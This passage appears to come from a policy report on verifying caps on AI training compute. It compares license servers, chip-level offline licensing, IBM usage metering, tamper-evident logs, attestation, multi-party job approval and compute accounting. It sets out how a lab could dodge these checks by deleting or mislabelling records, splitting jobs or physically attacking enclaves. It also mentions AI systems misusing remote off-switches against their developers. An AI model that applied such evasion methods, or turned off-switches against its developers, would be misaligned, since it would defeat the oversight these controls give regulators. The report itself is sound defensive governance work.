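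The system can also refuse paying customers. When a virtual machine stops abruptly, it may not return its license. NVIDIA (2025) warns that such licenses can stay checked out for seven days, and that sites that often create and destroy virtual machines can run out. It recommends a shorter lease. The server normally identifies a virtual machine by its network address, so a machine that crashes and restarts with a different address can also hold two licenses.

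Most large training runs would fall outside this system. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, says that ordinary CUDA programs need no license on bare metal or in a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself. The researcher's lab, which uses all eight GPUs in each of its 2,500 servers, could train without contacting a license server.

### How long a lease should last

With a short lease, a regulator can stop a lab soon after refusing a renewal. But a short lease also means that a fault in the license server stops lawful work sooner. Suppose the researcher's lab renews the licenses for its 20,000 H100s and the regulator then decides not to renew them again. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, the lab could still do this much computing:

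| Length of lease | Computing before it expires | Share of a 10^26 FLOP limit | Longest server outage the lab can ride out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.005% | 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.7% | 1 day |
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.8% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21% | 30 days |

The last column assumes that the outage begins just after a renewal. If it begins later, the lab has less time.

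A lease of a day to a week looks like a reasonable compromise for this cluster. A larger site would need a shorter lease because it does more computing in a day.

Backup servers make short leases safer. FlexNet supports a group of three license servers that keeps working as long as any two are running. Requiring two also prevents servers that lose contact with each other from each issuing the full number of licenses. A regulator could place its three servers in different buildings, though a bug in their shared software could still stop all of them.

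Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when a lease runs out. The choice resembles the one between "Fail" and "Ignore" in a Kubernetes webhook, but there are options in between, such as NVIDIA's stages. A gradual slowdown gives office workers time to save their files and call for help. It would be less useful in a training run, where GPUs usually wait for each other at every step. If the license for one server expired and its GPUs fell to an idle level, the other 2,499 servers would slow down too. A warning followed by enough time to save a checkpoint would probably do less damage, and the regulator could count the extra time against the limit.

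### Updates, support and contracts

Publishers know that some customers could defeat the check, so they don't rely on it alone. For some graphics deployments, NVIDIA does not enforce licensing in software and relies instead on the license agreement, which requires the customer to buy enough licenses. NVIDIA notes that in those deployments its standard status command reports the product as licensed even though no server has issued a license. An inspector could not tell from that output alone whether the customer had paid.

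Many software contracts also let the publisher audit the customer. A customer that breaks the terms risks a lawsuit and may lose technical support and future updates. For a company that will depend on the same design program for ten years, that loss can cost more than the licenses.

These pressures are weaker against a lab that wants to break a compute limit only once. The lab could finish its run on the software it already had, and losing updates and support would hurt only its later work.

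### Checks in firmware and silicon

Hardware makers can put the check where the customer's administrators can't easily reach it. IBM often ships its Z mainframes with more processor cores than the customer has paid to use. When the customer orders more capacity, IBM issues an electronic record for that machine, and the mainframe's firmware reads the record and turns on the extra cores. Under On/Off Capacity on Demand, the customer can activate cores temporarily. IBM controls the firmware that sets how many cores are available to the operating systems and programs that the customer's administrators control.

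Intel On Demand used a similar approach for features of Intel's Xeon server processors. The customer loads a signed activation file into the processor, which verifies the signature itself and enables the feature after a full restart. A customer who hadn't paid could not enable the feature by replacing the operating system, because the operating system only delivers the file.

Both designs avoid FlexNet's main weakness, since the customer's administrators can't skip the check by editing an ordinary program. They are a weaker precedent for resisting a determined attacker. A bank that runs its accounts on an IBM mainframe depends on IBM for repairs and has little reason to risk damaging the machine for a few extra cores. An AI lab or a government could gain much more from breaking into its chips.

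### Offline licensing for GPUs

A report by RAND, a US research organization, applies this kind of control to AI chips under the name "offline licensing". As Ansari describes it, a GPU drops to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expires. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand.

A fallback of 1 percent would stop the researcher's run in practice. The lab's 20,000 H100s would do the work of 200, and 10^26 FLOP would take 40 years. But a site with a million H100s would still have the equivalent of 10,000 and reach the same total in 292 days. A regulator that wanted one setting for every site would have to choose a lower fallback or switch the chips off completely.

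"Offline" means that the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection to a server. A design by Petrie that Ansari summarizes shows how this could work:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key permanently into the chip.
2. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to the authority.
3. The authority signs a license that includes this number, so the operator can't use an old license again.
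4. The chip verifies the signature and adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the circuits that depend on it stop working properly.

Petrie proposes repeating the checking circuit thousands of times across the chip, so that disabling one copy would achieve little. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would take up about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. According to Ansari, the drawback is that the copies are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them.

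*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) explains that a license can set a budget as well as an expiry date. A budget would let a regulator enforce a cap on total compute without trusting a ledger on the lab's machines. For the researcher's cluster, the authority could give each of the 20,000 GPUs an allowance of 5 × 10^21 operations. Together, those chips could not exceed 10^26 FLOP, however the lab divided its jobs or named its projects.

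The allowance would cover all of a chip's work, however, so a lab that also serves a popular chatbot would need a much larger allowance and could use it for training instead. The authority would also have to track every chip it licensed, including those a lab bought through another company.

A license server can't limit GPUs that don't check for a license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding offline licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, and estimates that some could support it within a year if they already have certain common security features. To be secure, a chip would at least have to reject unsigned firmware and block downgrades to versions without the check. It would also need protected memory, so that turning the power off didn't restore a used allowance. Labs would have a reason not to install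 the update, so a regulator would need a way to confirm that they had.

Checks built into the silicon would take longer to arrive than the firmware version. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that on-chip compute metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. But the firmware version would probably be easier to defeat, for example with the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe.

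Offline licensing would also give whoever holds the signing key a great deal of power. The holder could shut down another country's AI industry by refusing to renew its licenses, and Ansari expects many states to reject such an arrangement. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited allowances, letting every chip that relied on that key exceed the limit. If the key were built permanently into the silicon, replacing it would mean replacing the chips. Software publishers' keys can also leak, but this mainly costs them revenue.

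## Usage meters kept by the party that pays

A license server tracks only the checkouts in progress, but a limit on total compute requires a record of everything the lab has already used. Ansari cites an estimate that GPUs that can keep this record themselves are years away. Until then, software has to keep it, and the lab under the limit often runs that software.

IBM has a similar problem with customers who measure their own use of its software and pay based on the result. It charges them more when measurements are missing, which makes their figures more credible.

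### IBM's sub-capacity licenses

IBM sells much of its server software by processing capacity. Under full-capacity licensing, a customer pays for every active processor core in the physical machine, even if the program runs in one small virtual machine. Under sub-capacity licensing, the customer pays only for the cores available to that virtual machine, but has to run an approved measuring tool, usually the IBM License Metric Tool (ILMT), which IBM supplies free.

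IBM (2022) describes the customer's duties in its guide to the tool:

1. The customer sets up a central server and a database, and installs a scanning program on every machine that runs IBM software under sub-capacity terms. This includes test machines.
2. The scanners look for IBM programs. On some systems, a separate component called VM Manager also asks the hypervisor what physical hardware each virtual machine runs on.
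3. The tool records how many cores each program could use and reports the peak for the period.
4. The customer's staff check that the tool has matched each component to the right product, then review the report.
5. They produce a report at least once a quarter, keep it for two years and give it to IBM or its auditors on request.

A customer that doesn't produce the reports, or configures the tool incorrectly, has to pay for full capacity. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Compliance* rules out any grace period for buying missing licenses afterwards. Reports are required at least quarterly, but in its *Sub-Capacity FAQs Terms and Conditions*, IBM expects most customers to analyze, reconcile and sign them monthly, and some with fast-changing systems to do so weekly.

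IBM's *International Passport Advantage Agreement* (2024) governs these purchases. Customers who pay for full capacity have lighter record-keeping terms. SoftwareOne (2023), a software reseller, quotes a clause that lets these customers count licenses by hand and report once a year.

Suppose a customer runs an IBM program on 8 cores of a 64-core server. IBM prices many programs in Processor Value Units (PVUs), which give each type of core a weight, and this server's cores count as 70 PVUs each. The number of PVUs the customer must license depends on what it can document:

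| The customer's records | Cores counted | PVUs per core | PVUs to license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 70 | 560 |
| No hardware data from VM Manager | 8 | 120 | 960 |
| No valid report | 64 | 70 | 4,480 |

In the second row, the tool can't identify the server's processor, so it assumes the highest rate. IBM says this keeps the customer from buying too few licenses. In the third row, the customer owes eight times as much as it would with good records, so it has a financial reason to keep the meter working, even though a working meter produces the bill.

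A customer that can't get the tool working should open a support call, but IBM's rules still apply. If the customer later cites the call as an excuse for not complying, IBM may examine whether a real fault prevented compliance and whether the customer acted promptly.

The penalty works only if somebody notices the missing data. If a customer never installs the scanner on a machine, that machine doesn't appear in the report. IBM relies on audits to find such cases, and its *Preparing for Audit* says an independent auditor typically conducts them.

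For programs on Kubernetes, IBM requires a different tool, License Service, which identifies IBM products by annotations on their containers. Each copy of the tool covers only one cluster, so the customer has to combine the reports. A lab's training records would have both weaknesses, since its staff choose the project names and may run several clusters.

IBM's tool records the largest number of cores available to a program, which is also simpler to measure than total compute. A program that had eight cores for one day needs the same license as one that had them all quarter. The recorded peak may still be right if the tool misses a week of low use, whereas a meter for total GPU-hours has to cover every hour.

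### The mainframe's monthly report

Mainframe customers send IBM a monthly usage report, which they produce with IBM's Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool (SCRT). The tool combines data on processor activity with data on software use, according to IBM's *Getting Started with the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool*.

A mainframe's firmware divides the machine into partitions, each with its own operating system, and measures how much processor time each partition receives. Software in z/OS, IBM's main operating system for mainframes, then writes these figures into type 70 records.

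The product figures come from software. According to IntelliMagic, which sells mainframe analysis tools, programs register with z/OS when they run, and type 89 records store the processor time of each registered product. The firmware has no information about which IBM product a partition is running.

GPU metering could work the same way, with firmware or another source outside the staff's control supplying the total GPU time and the scheduler supplying the breakdown by job. If the job records added up to less than the total, the verifier would know how much was missing. IBM's arrangement still requires some trust in the customer, though, because even the firmware's figures on the mainframe pass through files that the customer collects.

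The reporting rules make it harder for the customer to leave out an awkward day or system. Each reporting period runs from the start of the second day of one month to the start of the second day of the next. IBM's *z/OS Planning for Sub-Capacity Pricing* requires the newest version of the tool. The customer has to include IBM's two record types for every z/OS system on the machine, and doesn't qualify for the lower charges without a monthly report.

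The process allows for honest gaps in the data, but the customer has to explain them in a field headed "Justification for low data collection". Broadcom, which also sells mainframe software, tells customers they can fill this in with a plain text editor before uploading the report. A regulator that accepted written explanations would need people to judge them, and the number of explanations would grow with the number of clusters.

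### Charging a lab for its missing hours

Both IBM schemes make the customer responsible for missing data. Under an equivalent rule for a compute limit, any GPU-hour without a valid record would count as training.

Suppose the researcher's lab runs its 20,000 H100s for a year, or 1.75 × 10^8 GPU-hours, under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Its records cover 90 percent of those hours. They show 3.5 × 10^7 GPU-hours of training in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, which comes to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and list the rest as inference. The other 10 percent, about 1.75 × 10^7 GPU-hours, has no records. The lab's total depends heavily on how the verifier counts them:

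| Treatment of the missing hours | FLOP added | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Assume the same mix of work as in the recorded hours | 0.6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Count them all as training, in BF16 at 40% utilization | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Count them all as training, in FP8 at the full peak rate | 12.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

The verifier can't assume that the missing records have the same mix as the rest, because a lab that wants to hide training can choose which hours of records to lose. The assumption would be reasonable if the records had gone missing at random.

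Counting every missing hour as training is safer, but the total still depends on the rate the verifier assumes. If the lab secretly trained in FP8 at 40 percent utilization during those hours, it would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier would count only half of that under the third treatment. Counting the missing hours at the peak FP8 rate removes any gain from deleting records, much as IBM's assumption of 120 PVUs per core does.

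This is harsh on an honest lab that loses records. A lab with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of its budget left would be counted as over the limit if it lost more than 4 percent of the year's records, which a single database failure could cause. The lab would therefore want a second recorder on separate machines. A regulator could also choose not to count the missing time when outside evidence, such as power meter readings, showed that the GPUs had been off.

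The rule can't charge a lab for GPUs that it never declared, so the verifier would still need a separate count of the chips.

### Meters for cloud customers

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem in cloud computing, where customers have to trust the provider's bill. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services*, Sekar and Maniatis (2011) argued that a customer should be able to confirm that its programs consumed the resources on the bill and that this consumption was justified under an agreed policy. For example, a customer might be billed for extra processor time that its programs used only because the provider had put too many other tenants on the same machine.

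Two years later, Chen, Maniatis and colleagues built ALIBI, a prototype that placed a monitor beneath the provider's virtualization software to observe how much processor time and memory each customer's virtual machine received. The customer could compare the monitor's report with the bill. The design follows Anderson's idea of a reference monitor but depends on a lot of code. In *VERICOUNT* (2019), Tople, Park and colleagues object that ALIBI has to trust the entire Linux kernel and KVM, the hypervisor built into it. Their system measures programs in Linux containers and uses hardware isolation to protect the meter.

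These meters are mainly meant to detect a provider overstating use. A customer who disputes a bill for 1,000 processor-hours wants evidence that its programs used at least that much, whereas a verifier of a compute limit needs evidence that the lab used no more than it declared. Accurately measuring one customer's work can settle the billing dispute, but accurately measuring a lab's declared jobs doesn't rule out other jobs on machines without the meter.

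As Tople and colleagues point out, cloud customers also have a reason to misstate their usage, because they want a smaller bill. Providers want a larger one, so each side has a reason to check the other's figures. A lab that meters its own cluster has no other party to check its figures.

### Logs that expose later changes

A lab could report its usage correctly at first and change the records after learning that an inspection was coming. Cryptography offers a good defense against this. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), designed a log that an untrusted party can keep without being able to change old entries undetected. The design uses hashes, which change if anyone edits the data behind them:

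1. A server sends a record to the log, and the log keeper computes the record's hash.
2. The log keeper combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This top hash depends on every record in the log.
3. The log keeper signs the top hash and publishes it with a version number. This is called a commitment.
4. An auditor can ask for any record. The log keeper supplies it along with the few other hashes needed to recompute the top hash. If the result matches the commitment, the record is unchanged.
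5. An auditor can also choose two commitments from different dates and require proof that the later log still contains everything in the earlier one.

The proofs stay small because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. A log of eight records has three levels, and one of 80 million has about 27. For a log of 80 million records, Crosby and Wallach's proof was 3 kilobytes. An older method, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, might need 800 megabytes for the same proof.

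Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 records a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures. They also report more than 8,000 audits a second. If each of the researcher's 2,500 servers wrote one record a minute, the log would receive about 42 records a second, or 2.4 percent of the 1,750 that one core could add. Computing power is therefore no obstacle to using such a log on a large AI cluster.

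The log needs regular audits, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Otherwise, a lab could keep two logs and show each auditor a different one. To catch this, the auditors compare the commitments they have received, or the lab publishes every commitment where all of them can see it.

The log protects a record only after a server has correctly added it, which is its main weakness when used to enforce a compute limit. Crosby and Wallach trust the machines that send records to follow the rules when they add them, and acknowledge that a malicious machine could insert garbage. In a lab's cluster, the lab owns all of those machines. If a server trains a model for a month and never sends a record, every proof will still be valid. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, a 2019 explainer, similarly notes that whoever keeps a log may benefit from leaving things out.

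Even when a server sends its records to the log, each record is unprotected for a short time after the event. This time grows when the system is busy, and an intruder can use it to change or remove the record.

A fixed reporting schedule makes omissions easier to find. A regulator could require every server to send a numbered record each minute, even when idle. If a server sent nothing, the missing-data rule would charge the lab the peak rate for the gap. To avoid the charge, the lab would have to write a false record within the minute, before it knew which records the verifier would examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this idea to AI by having the verifier randomly sample records that the operator committed to in advance.

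The lab could still have a program label training as inference every minute, and the log would preserve those false reports perfectly.

### Cash registers and unrecorded sales

Tax authorities face the same two problems, deletion and omission, in shops and restaurants that take cash. The owner keeps the cash register and pays tax on the sales it records. Some owners have used programs called zappers, which delete some of the day's cash sales and adjust the remaining records so the totals still match.

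Authorities in Quebec, Sweden and Germany responded by requiring a secure device in or attached to the register. The device generally produces a code or signature for each sale as the register records it, and the owner can't edit the device's memory. If the owner later deletes the sale from the register, an inspector can find the discrepancy.

The device can't record a sale that the cashier never enters, so the authorities depend on people outside the business to detect one. An inspector can buy a meal and check whether they get a receipt, and a customer who keeps a receipt has evidence that the owner can't destroy. A lab that trains a model on its own GPUs has no customer with a receipt for the run. The nearest equivalents are other companies' records, such as the chip supplier's deliveries and the electric utility's meter readings.

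## Control planes attested, co-signed or run by an outside party

A tax inspector can rely on the secure device in a cash register because the shop owner can't edit it. A lab's scheduler has no such protected part, but an outsider could still gain some control over it by checking which software it runs, requiring outside approval for large jobs, or running the scheduler in the lab's place.

### Measured boot and the signed quote

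Attestation, which AWS customers can already use for their own instances, could also cover a scheduler. Suppose the researcher's lab agrees to run an approved version of Slurm on a controller machine that contains a TPM. A verifier could check this in five steps:

1. When the machine powers on, its firmware computes a hash of the next program and sends it to the TPM before starting that program. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to Slurm's controller. Engineers call this measured boot.
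2. The TPM hashes each new value together with the one it already holds. The result depends on every program in the chain and on their order, and software can't simply overwrite it.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The TPM signs that number and its stored value with a key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is a quote, and the random number stops the lab from reusing an old one.
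4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate for that TPM.
5. The verifier works out what value the published code should produce and compares it with the quote.

Slurm's open-source code makes the last step possible if the verifier can build exactly the same program files as the lab. Every bug fix changes the value, so someone has to keep a list of approved versions.

The cap is a harder problem, because an administrator can change it while the controller is running without changing the attestation quote. To prevent this, the approved software would have to reject any new cap that the verifier had not signed.

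An administrator with full rights could also alter the controller in memory after it had started, and the TPM would still hold the old value. The approved system would therefore have to keep the lab's own administrators out, which would be difficult because the software needs regular repair.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a service under this kind of restriction for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It is meant to keep users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, and only predefined logs and metrics can leave them. Each server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

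Apple records the measurements of every production software release in a public log that it can't edit undetected. It also publishes the software so that researchers can compare it with the log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches the log can read it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* presents tools that outsiders can use to study the system and verify its claims, and the company pays for important findings. However, Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it. A verifier of a compute limit would need to see the code before it ran, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

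Apple also checks the hardware. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server and inspects the server again when it reaches the data center. An outside observer watches the data center inspection.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). The servers there use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the most sensitive components must produce attestations rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or compromised vendor should not be able to fake them. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

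The system shows that a large company can run AI servers that its own staff can't log in to. But Apple still writes and signs the software, so it could release a version that kept users' data. The log would make that version hard to hide but wouldn't prevent its release.

Apple's system also works because the server needs data from the user's device, which withholds it if the attestation is wrong. A compute limit lacks this safeguard because a lab that trains a model already has the chips, the code and the data. If the lab's scheduler fails attestation, the verifier learns that something is wrong, but the job keeps running. To stop the job, the verifier would have to control something the lab needs, such as a license that the chips check.

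### What a valid quote leaves out

A valid quote from the controller proves only that the controller loaded the approved software. The lab could still start programs directly on its compute servers, so each server would have to attest too. For the researcher's job, the verifier would collect 2,501 quotes, one from the controller and one from each of the 2,500 GPU servers.

A verifier could receive 2,501 valid attestation quotes from one cluster and still not know about a second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing from ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, a verifier has to account for all the work done in known data centers and establish that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

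Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in its service, but the list doesn't include Google's other servers. That is enough for users, because their devices send nothing to unlisted machines. But a verifier checking a compute limit is worried about the unlisted machines.

GPUs have been harder to attest than ordinary processors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet support jobs running across multiple GPUs, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. A large training run needs that support across thousands of GPUs.

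Researchers published several physical attacks on server enclaves in 2025, one of which also broke GPU attestation. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both consider attacks requiring physical access outside their products' threat model. Intel takes the same position on its newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

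The vendors' position is at least understandable for cloud customers, since the provider guards the building, but a lab under a compute limit guards its own building and can open any server in it. Apple plans for attackers who can reach its machines, but part of its defense is that someone who broke into a few servers could not steer a chosen user's data to them. That defense doesn't help with a compute limit, because the possible attacker owns every server.

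### Two of three signatures

A different approach lets the lab keep its scheduler but requires outside approval for large jobs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the general idea "shareable execution control" and gives the example of a computer that needs passwords from several people before it runs a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to AI training and compares it to the locks on nuclear weapons, which take more than one authorized person to open.

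Suppose any job on more than 1,000 GPUs needs two of three signatures, and the lab, a regulator and an independent auditor each hold a key. The researcher asks for 20,000 GPUs for 30 days:

1. The lab's software computes a hash of the request, including the number of GPUs, the time limit and the program, and the lab signs it.
2. The regulator and the auditor review the request. Either can approve it by signing the same hash.
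3. Before the job starts, a checking program confirms that two different parties have signed this exact request.
4. After 30 days the job ends, and the researcher needs new signatures to continue.

If both outsiders refuse the second request, the lab has done at most 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need five approvals. Requiring a new signature for every correction to the program would add many more. The lab would therefore probably ask the outsiders to sign only the size and length of the job, which would leave them knowing much less about what they were approving.

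The lab could avoid the size threshold by compute structuring, for example by submitting 20 jobs of 1,000 GPUs each. The checking program would therefore have to add up related jobs.

The location of the check determines whom it binds:

| Where the signature check runs | Who can't remove it | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm plugin or Kubernetes webhook | Users without administrator rights | The operator deletes it |
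| Provider's off-host control plane | Tenants | The provider changes its own software |
| Attested scheduler that excludes the lab's staff | The lab, on attested machines | The lab uses other machines or attacks the hardware |
| AI chip | Anyone who has only such chips | Older chips, or a physical attack on the new ones |

Only the last two rows limit a lab that runs its own cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests changing the software and hardware of AI chips so that they process a job only if all the required parties have signed it. Data-center software could enforce similar rules without new chips, as the paper notes, if someone other than the lab controls that software.

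Ansari rates multiparty control of training as speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness. No prototype exists. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys and how, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

Some of these questions come down to the number of signatures. Assume that the lab always signs its own requests, and that each outsider can respond in time on 95 percent of occasions, independently of the others:

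| Signatures required | Outsiders needed to approve | Outsiders needed to block | Chance that enough can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 99.75% |
| 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 90.25% |
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 | 99.3% |

If a job needs two of three signatures and the lab holds one, the lab has to persuade only one outsider, which may be easy if that outsider is an auditor it pays. Requiring all three signatures fixes this but lets either outsider block every job, even just by being unavailable. Adding a third outsider and requiring three of four signatures looks better, because the lab then needs two outsiders to agree and no single outsider can block a job.

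The outsiders also need enough information to judge a request, but labs keep the details of their training runs secret. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting what signatories see, and perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a lab prove a statement about a run without revealing the details.

### An outside company at the controls

An outside party could also run the whole scheduler. The lab would then have only a user's rights, and the limits described earlier would apply to it much as they do to any other user. Governments and companies have tried related arrangements to protect data and to control exports, but not to cap AI training.

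Microsoft opened a separate German cloud in 2016 for customers who worried about US access to their data. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data as the data trustee. Microsoft's staff could reach it only with permission from T-Systems or the customer. Microsoft still supplied the software. Customers paid more than for Microsoft's ordinary cloud and received new features later. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

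This precedent is encouraging for separating the software's maker from the people with administrator access, but its cost is discouraging. T-Systems guarded data, whereas a compute trustee would have to control the quotas, the job records and every machine with a GPU. Delays would also affect an AI lab more than an office customer, because the lab's engineers constantly change their cluster software.

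TikTok gave Oracle a role closer to an inspector's. Under a plan called Project Texas, Oracle would host American users' data, review TikTok's source code and build the app from the reviewed code. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan. In 2024, the US government told a federal court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years. Anderson's panel had rejected a much smaller operating system, with 300,000 instructions, as too large to verify.

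Congress was not satisfied and passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the US business or face a ban. A joint venture took over much of that business in January 2026, with Oracle as its security partner. Oracle also owns 15 percent of the venture, so it now profits from the business whose system it checks. A regulator choosing a trustee for a lab would want to rule out this conflict of interest, which could be difficult because many cloud companies have invested in labs or sell to them.

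G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is subject to a weaker form of outside control. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. G42 keeps such chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. G42 appears to remain the operator, so the US government's main leverage is its power to refuse further chips. That may be enough while G42 wants to keep growing, but the government can't use it to stop a particular job.

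One party can run the scheduler while another sets the limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that cloud companies enforce limits on total computing but that regulation set the conditions, because a company that sells computing has a reason to allow too much of it. Choosing a trusted party is even harder between rival states. Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that all major powers would trust, so they want to build the trusted party into the chip.

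### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Labs have recently offered to let outsiders work inside the company without giving them control of the machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

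Neither commitment makes an outsider the operator. An evaluator who works inside a lab might notice a large undeclared run from conversations or from the size of a new model. But to check a compute limit properly, the evaluator would need a list of all the lab's clusters, permission to read their job databases and a way to keep copies of them outside the company. Evaluators who came to test models would not automatically have any of these. METR and Redwood's researchers, for example, did not check whether OpenAI's training had paused.

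Audits of internal controls usually cover procedures. Apple commissions such audits for Private Cloud Compute and publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. Apple says the auditor examines how the company admits servers to the service, keeps checking them and protects the information on them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves.

A lab's auditor could test whether two people had approved every change to a compute cap during the year. This would be useful evidence, and the auditor could collect it without seeing any model or training data. But the auditor could certify the approval procedure without adding up the lab's GPU-hours, so a regulator that wanted the total would have to require it in the terms of the audit.

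### The power to disrupt

An outside party that can stop a forbidden training run can usually stop a lawful one too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that criminals, or even AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing that people depend on. It also points out that requiring several approvals can spread power, because nobody can start a dangerous run alone, but also gives great power to everyone who holds a veto. For these reasons, it considers such controls justified only when the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

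Regulators can reduce this danger by giving the outsider narrower rights. A signatory who approves only new jobs above a certain size can't shut down a chatbot that is already running or read the lab's code. A trustee with full administrator rights over the scheduler, or anyone who stole the trustee's password, could shut down the chatbot at once and possibly read the code.

Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. ARCHES adds that an institution with this kind of access should lose it after abusing it or suffering a security breach. These safeguards are easier to apply to an active command than to a refusal. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, chips could stop working unless they received a firmware update about every three months. Whoever supplied the updates could then stop the chips by not sending one, and a rule about approving shutdown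 commands would not apply.

Ansari notes that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several countries are only concepts without detailed designs. Extra keyholders help only if they are independent. If a regulator, an auditor and a trustee all answer to the same government, that government can block any job or approve one of its own.

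## Checking scheduler records against independent measurements

Job records are useful even to a verifier who distrusts the lab that kept them. They are a detailed claim about which GPUs ran which jobs, and when. The verifier can compare that claim with facts the lab can't change by editing records, such as the number of chips in the building and the electricity they draw. A lab that falsifies its records has to make them fit those facts too.

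The lab has to submit its records, or commit to them in a tamper-evident log, before it knows what the verifier has measured, because otherwise it could write the records to match the measurements.

### Compute accounting

A cloud provider can use compute accounting to put an upper bound on one customer's work. A verifier can apply the same method to a lab's whole data center and tighten the bound by subtracting work it has checked:

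1. Count the GPUs and multiply by the hours in the period.
2. Add up the GPU-hours in the scheduler's records.
3. Check a sample of the recorded jobs to see whether they were what the lab declared.
4. If the sample holds up, subtract the recorded hours from the total.
5. Convert the remaining hours into FLOP and ask whether they could hide a violation.

Suppose the researcher's lab has agreed not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million GPU-hours in 30 days, and its scheduler recorded 11.5 million. The missing 2.9 million are equivalent to about 4,000 GPUs working all month. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, they could perform:

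2.9 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The missing hours from one such month don't provide enough compute for a forbidden run, but those from three months do. At the peak FP8 rate, however, one month's missing hours come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cautious verifier couldn't rule out a violation even in the first month.

Many of the missing hours probably have an innocent explanation. GPUs break, and servers wait for repairs or for the next job. The verifier can tolerate some unexplained hours, but the tolerable share shrinks the longer the lab can keep accumulating them:

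| Period | Unexplained share that allows 10^25 FLOP, BF16 at 40% utilization | Same, FP8 at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% | 9.7% |
| 90 days | 16% | 3.2% |
| 1 year | 4.0% | 0.8% |

At larger sites, the verifier can leave an even smaller share of GPU-hours unaccounted for. A million H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^25 FLOP in seven hours, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of a year's GPU-hours.

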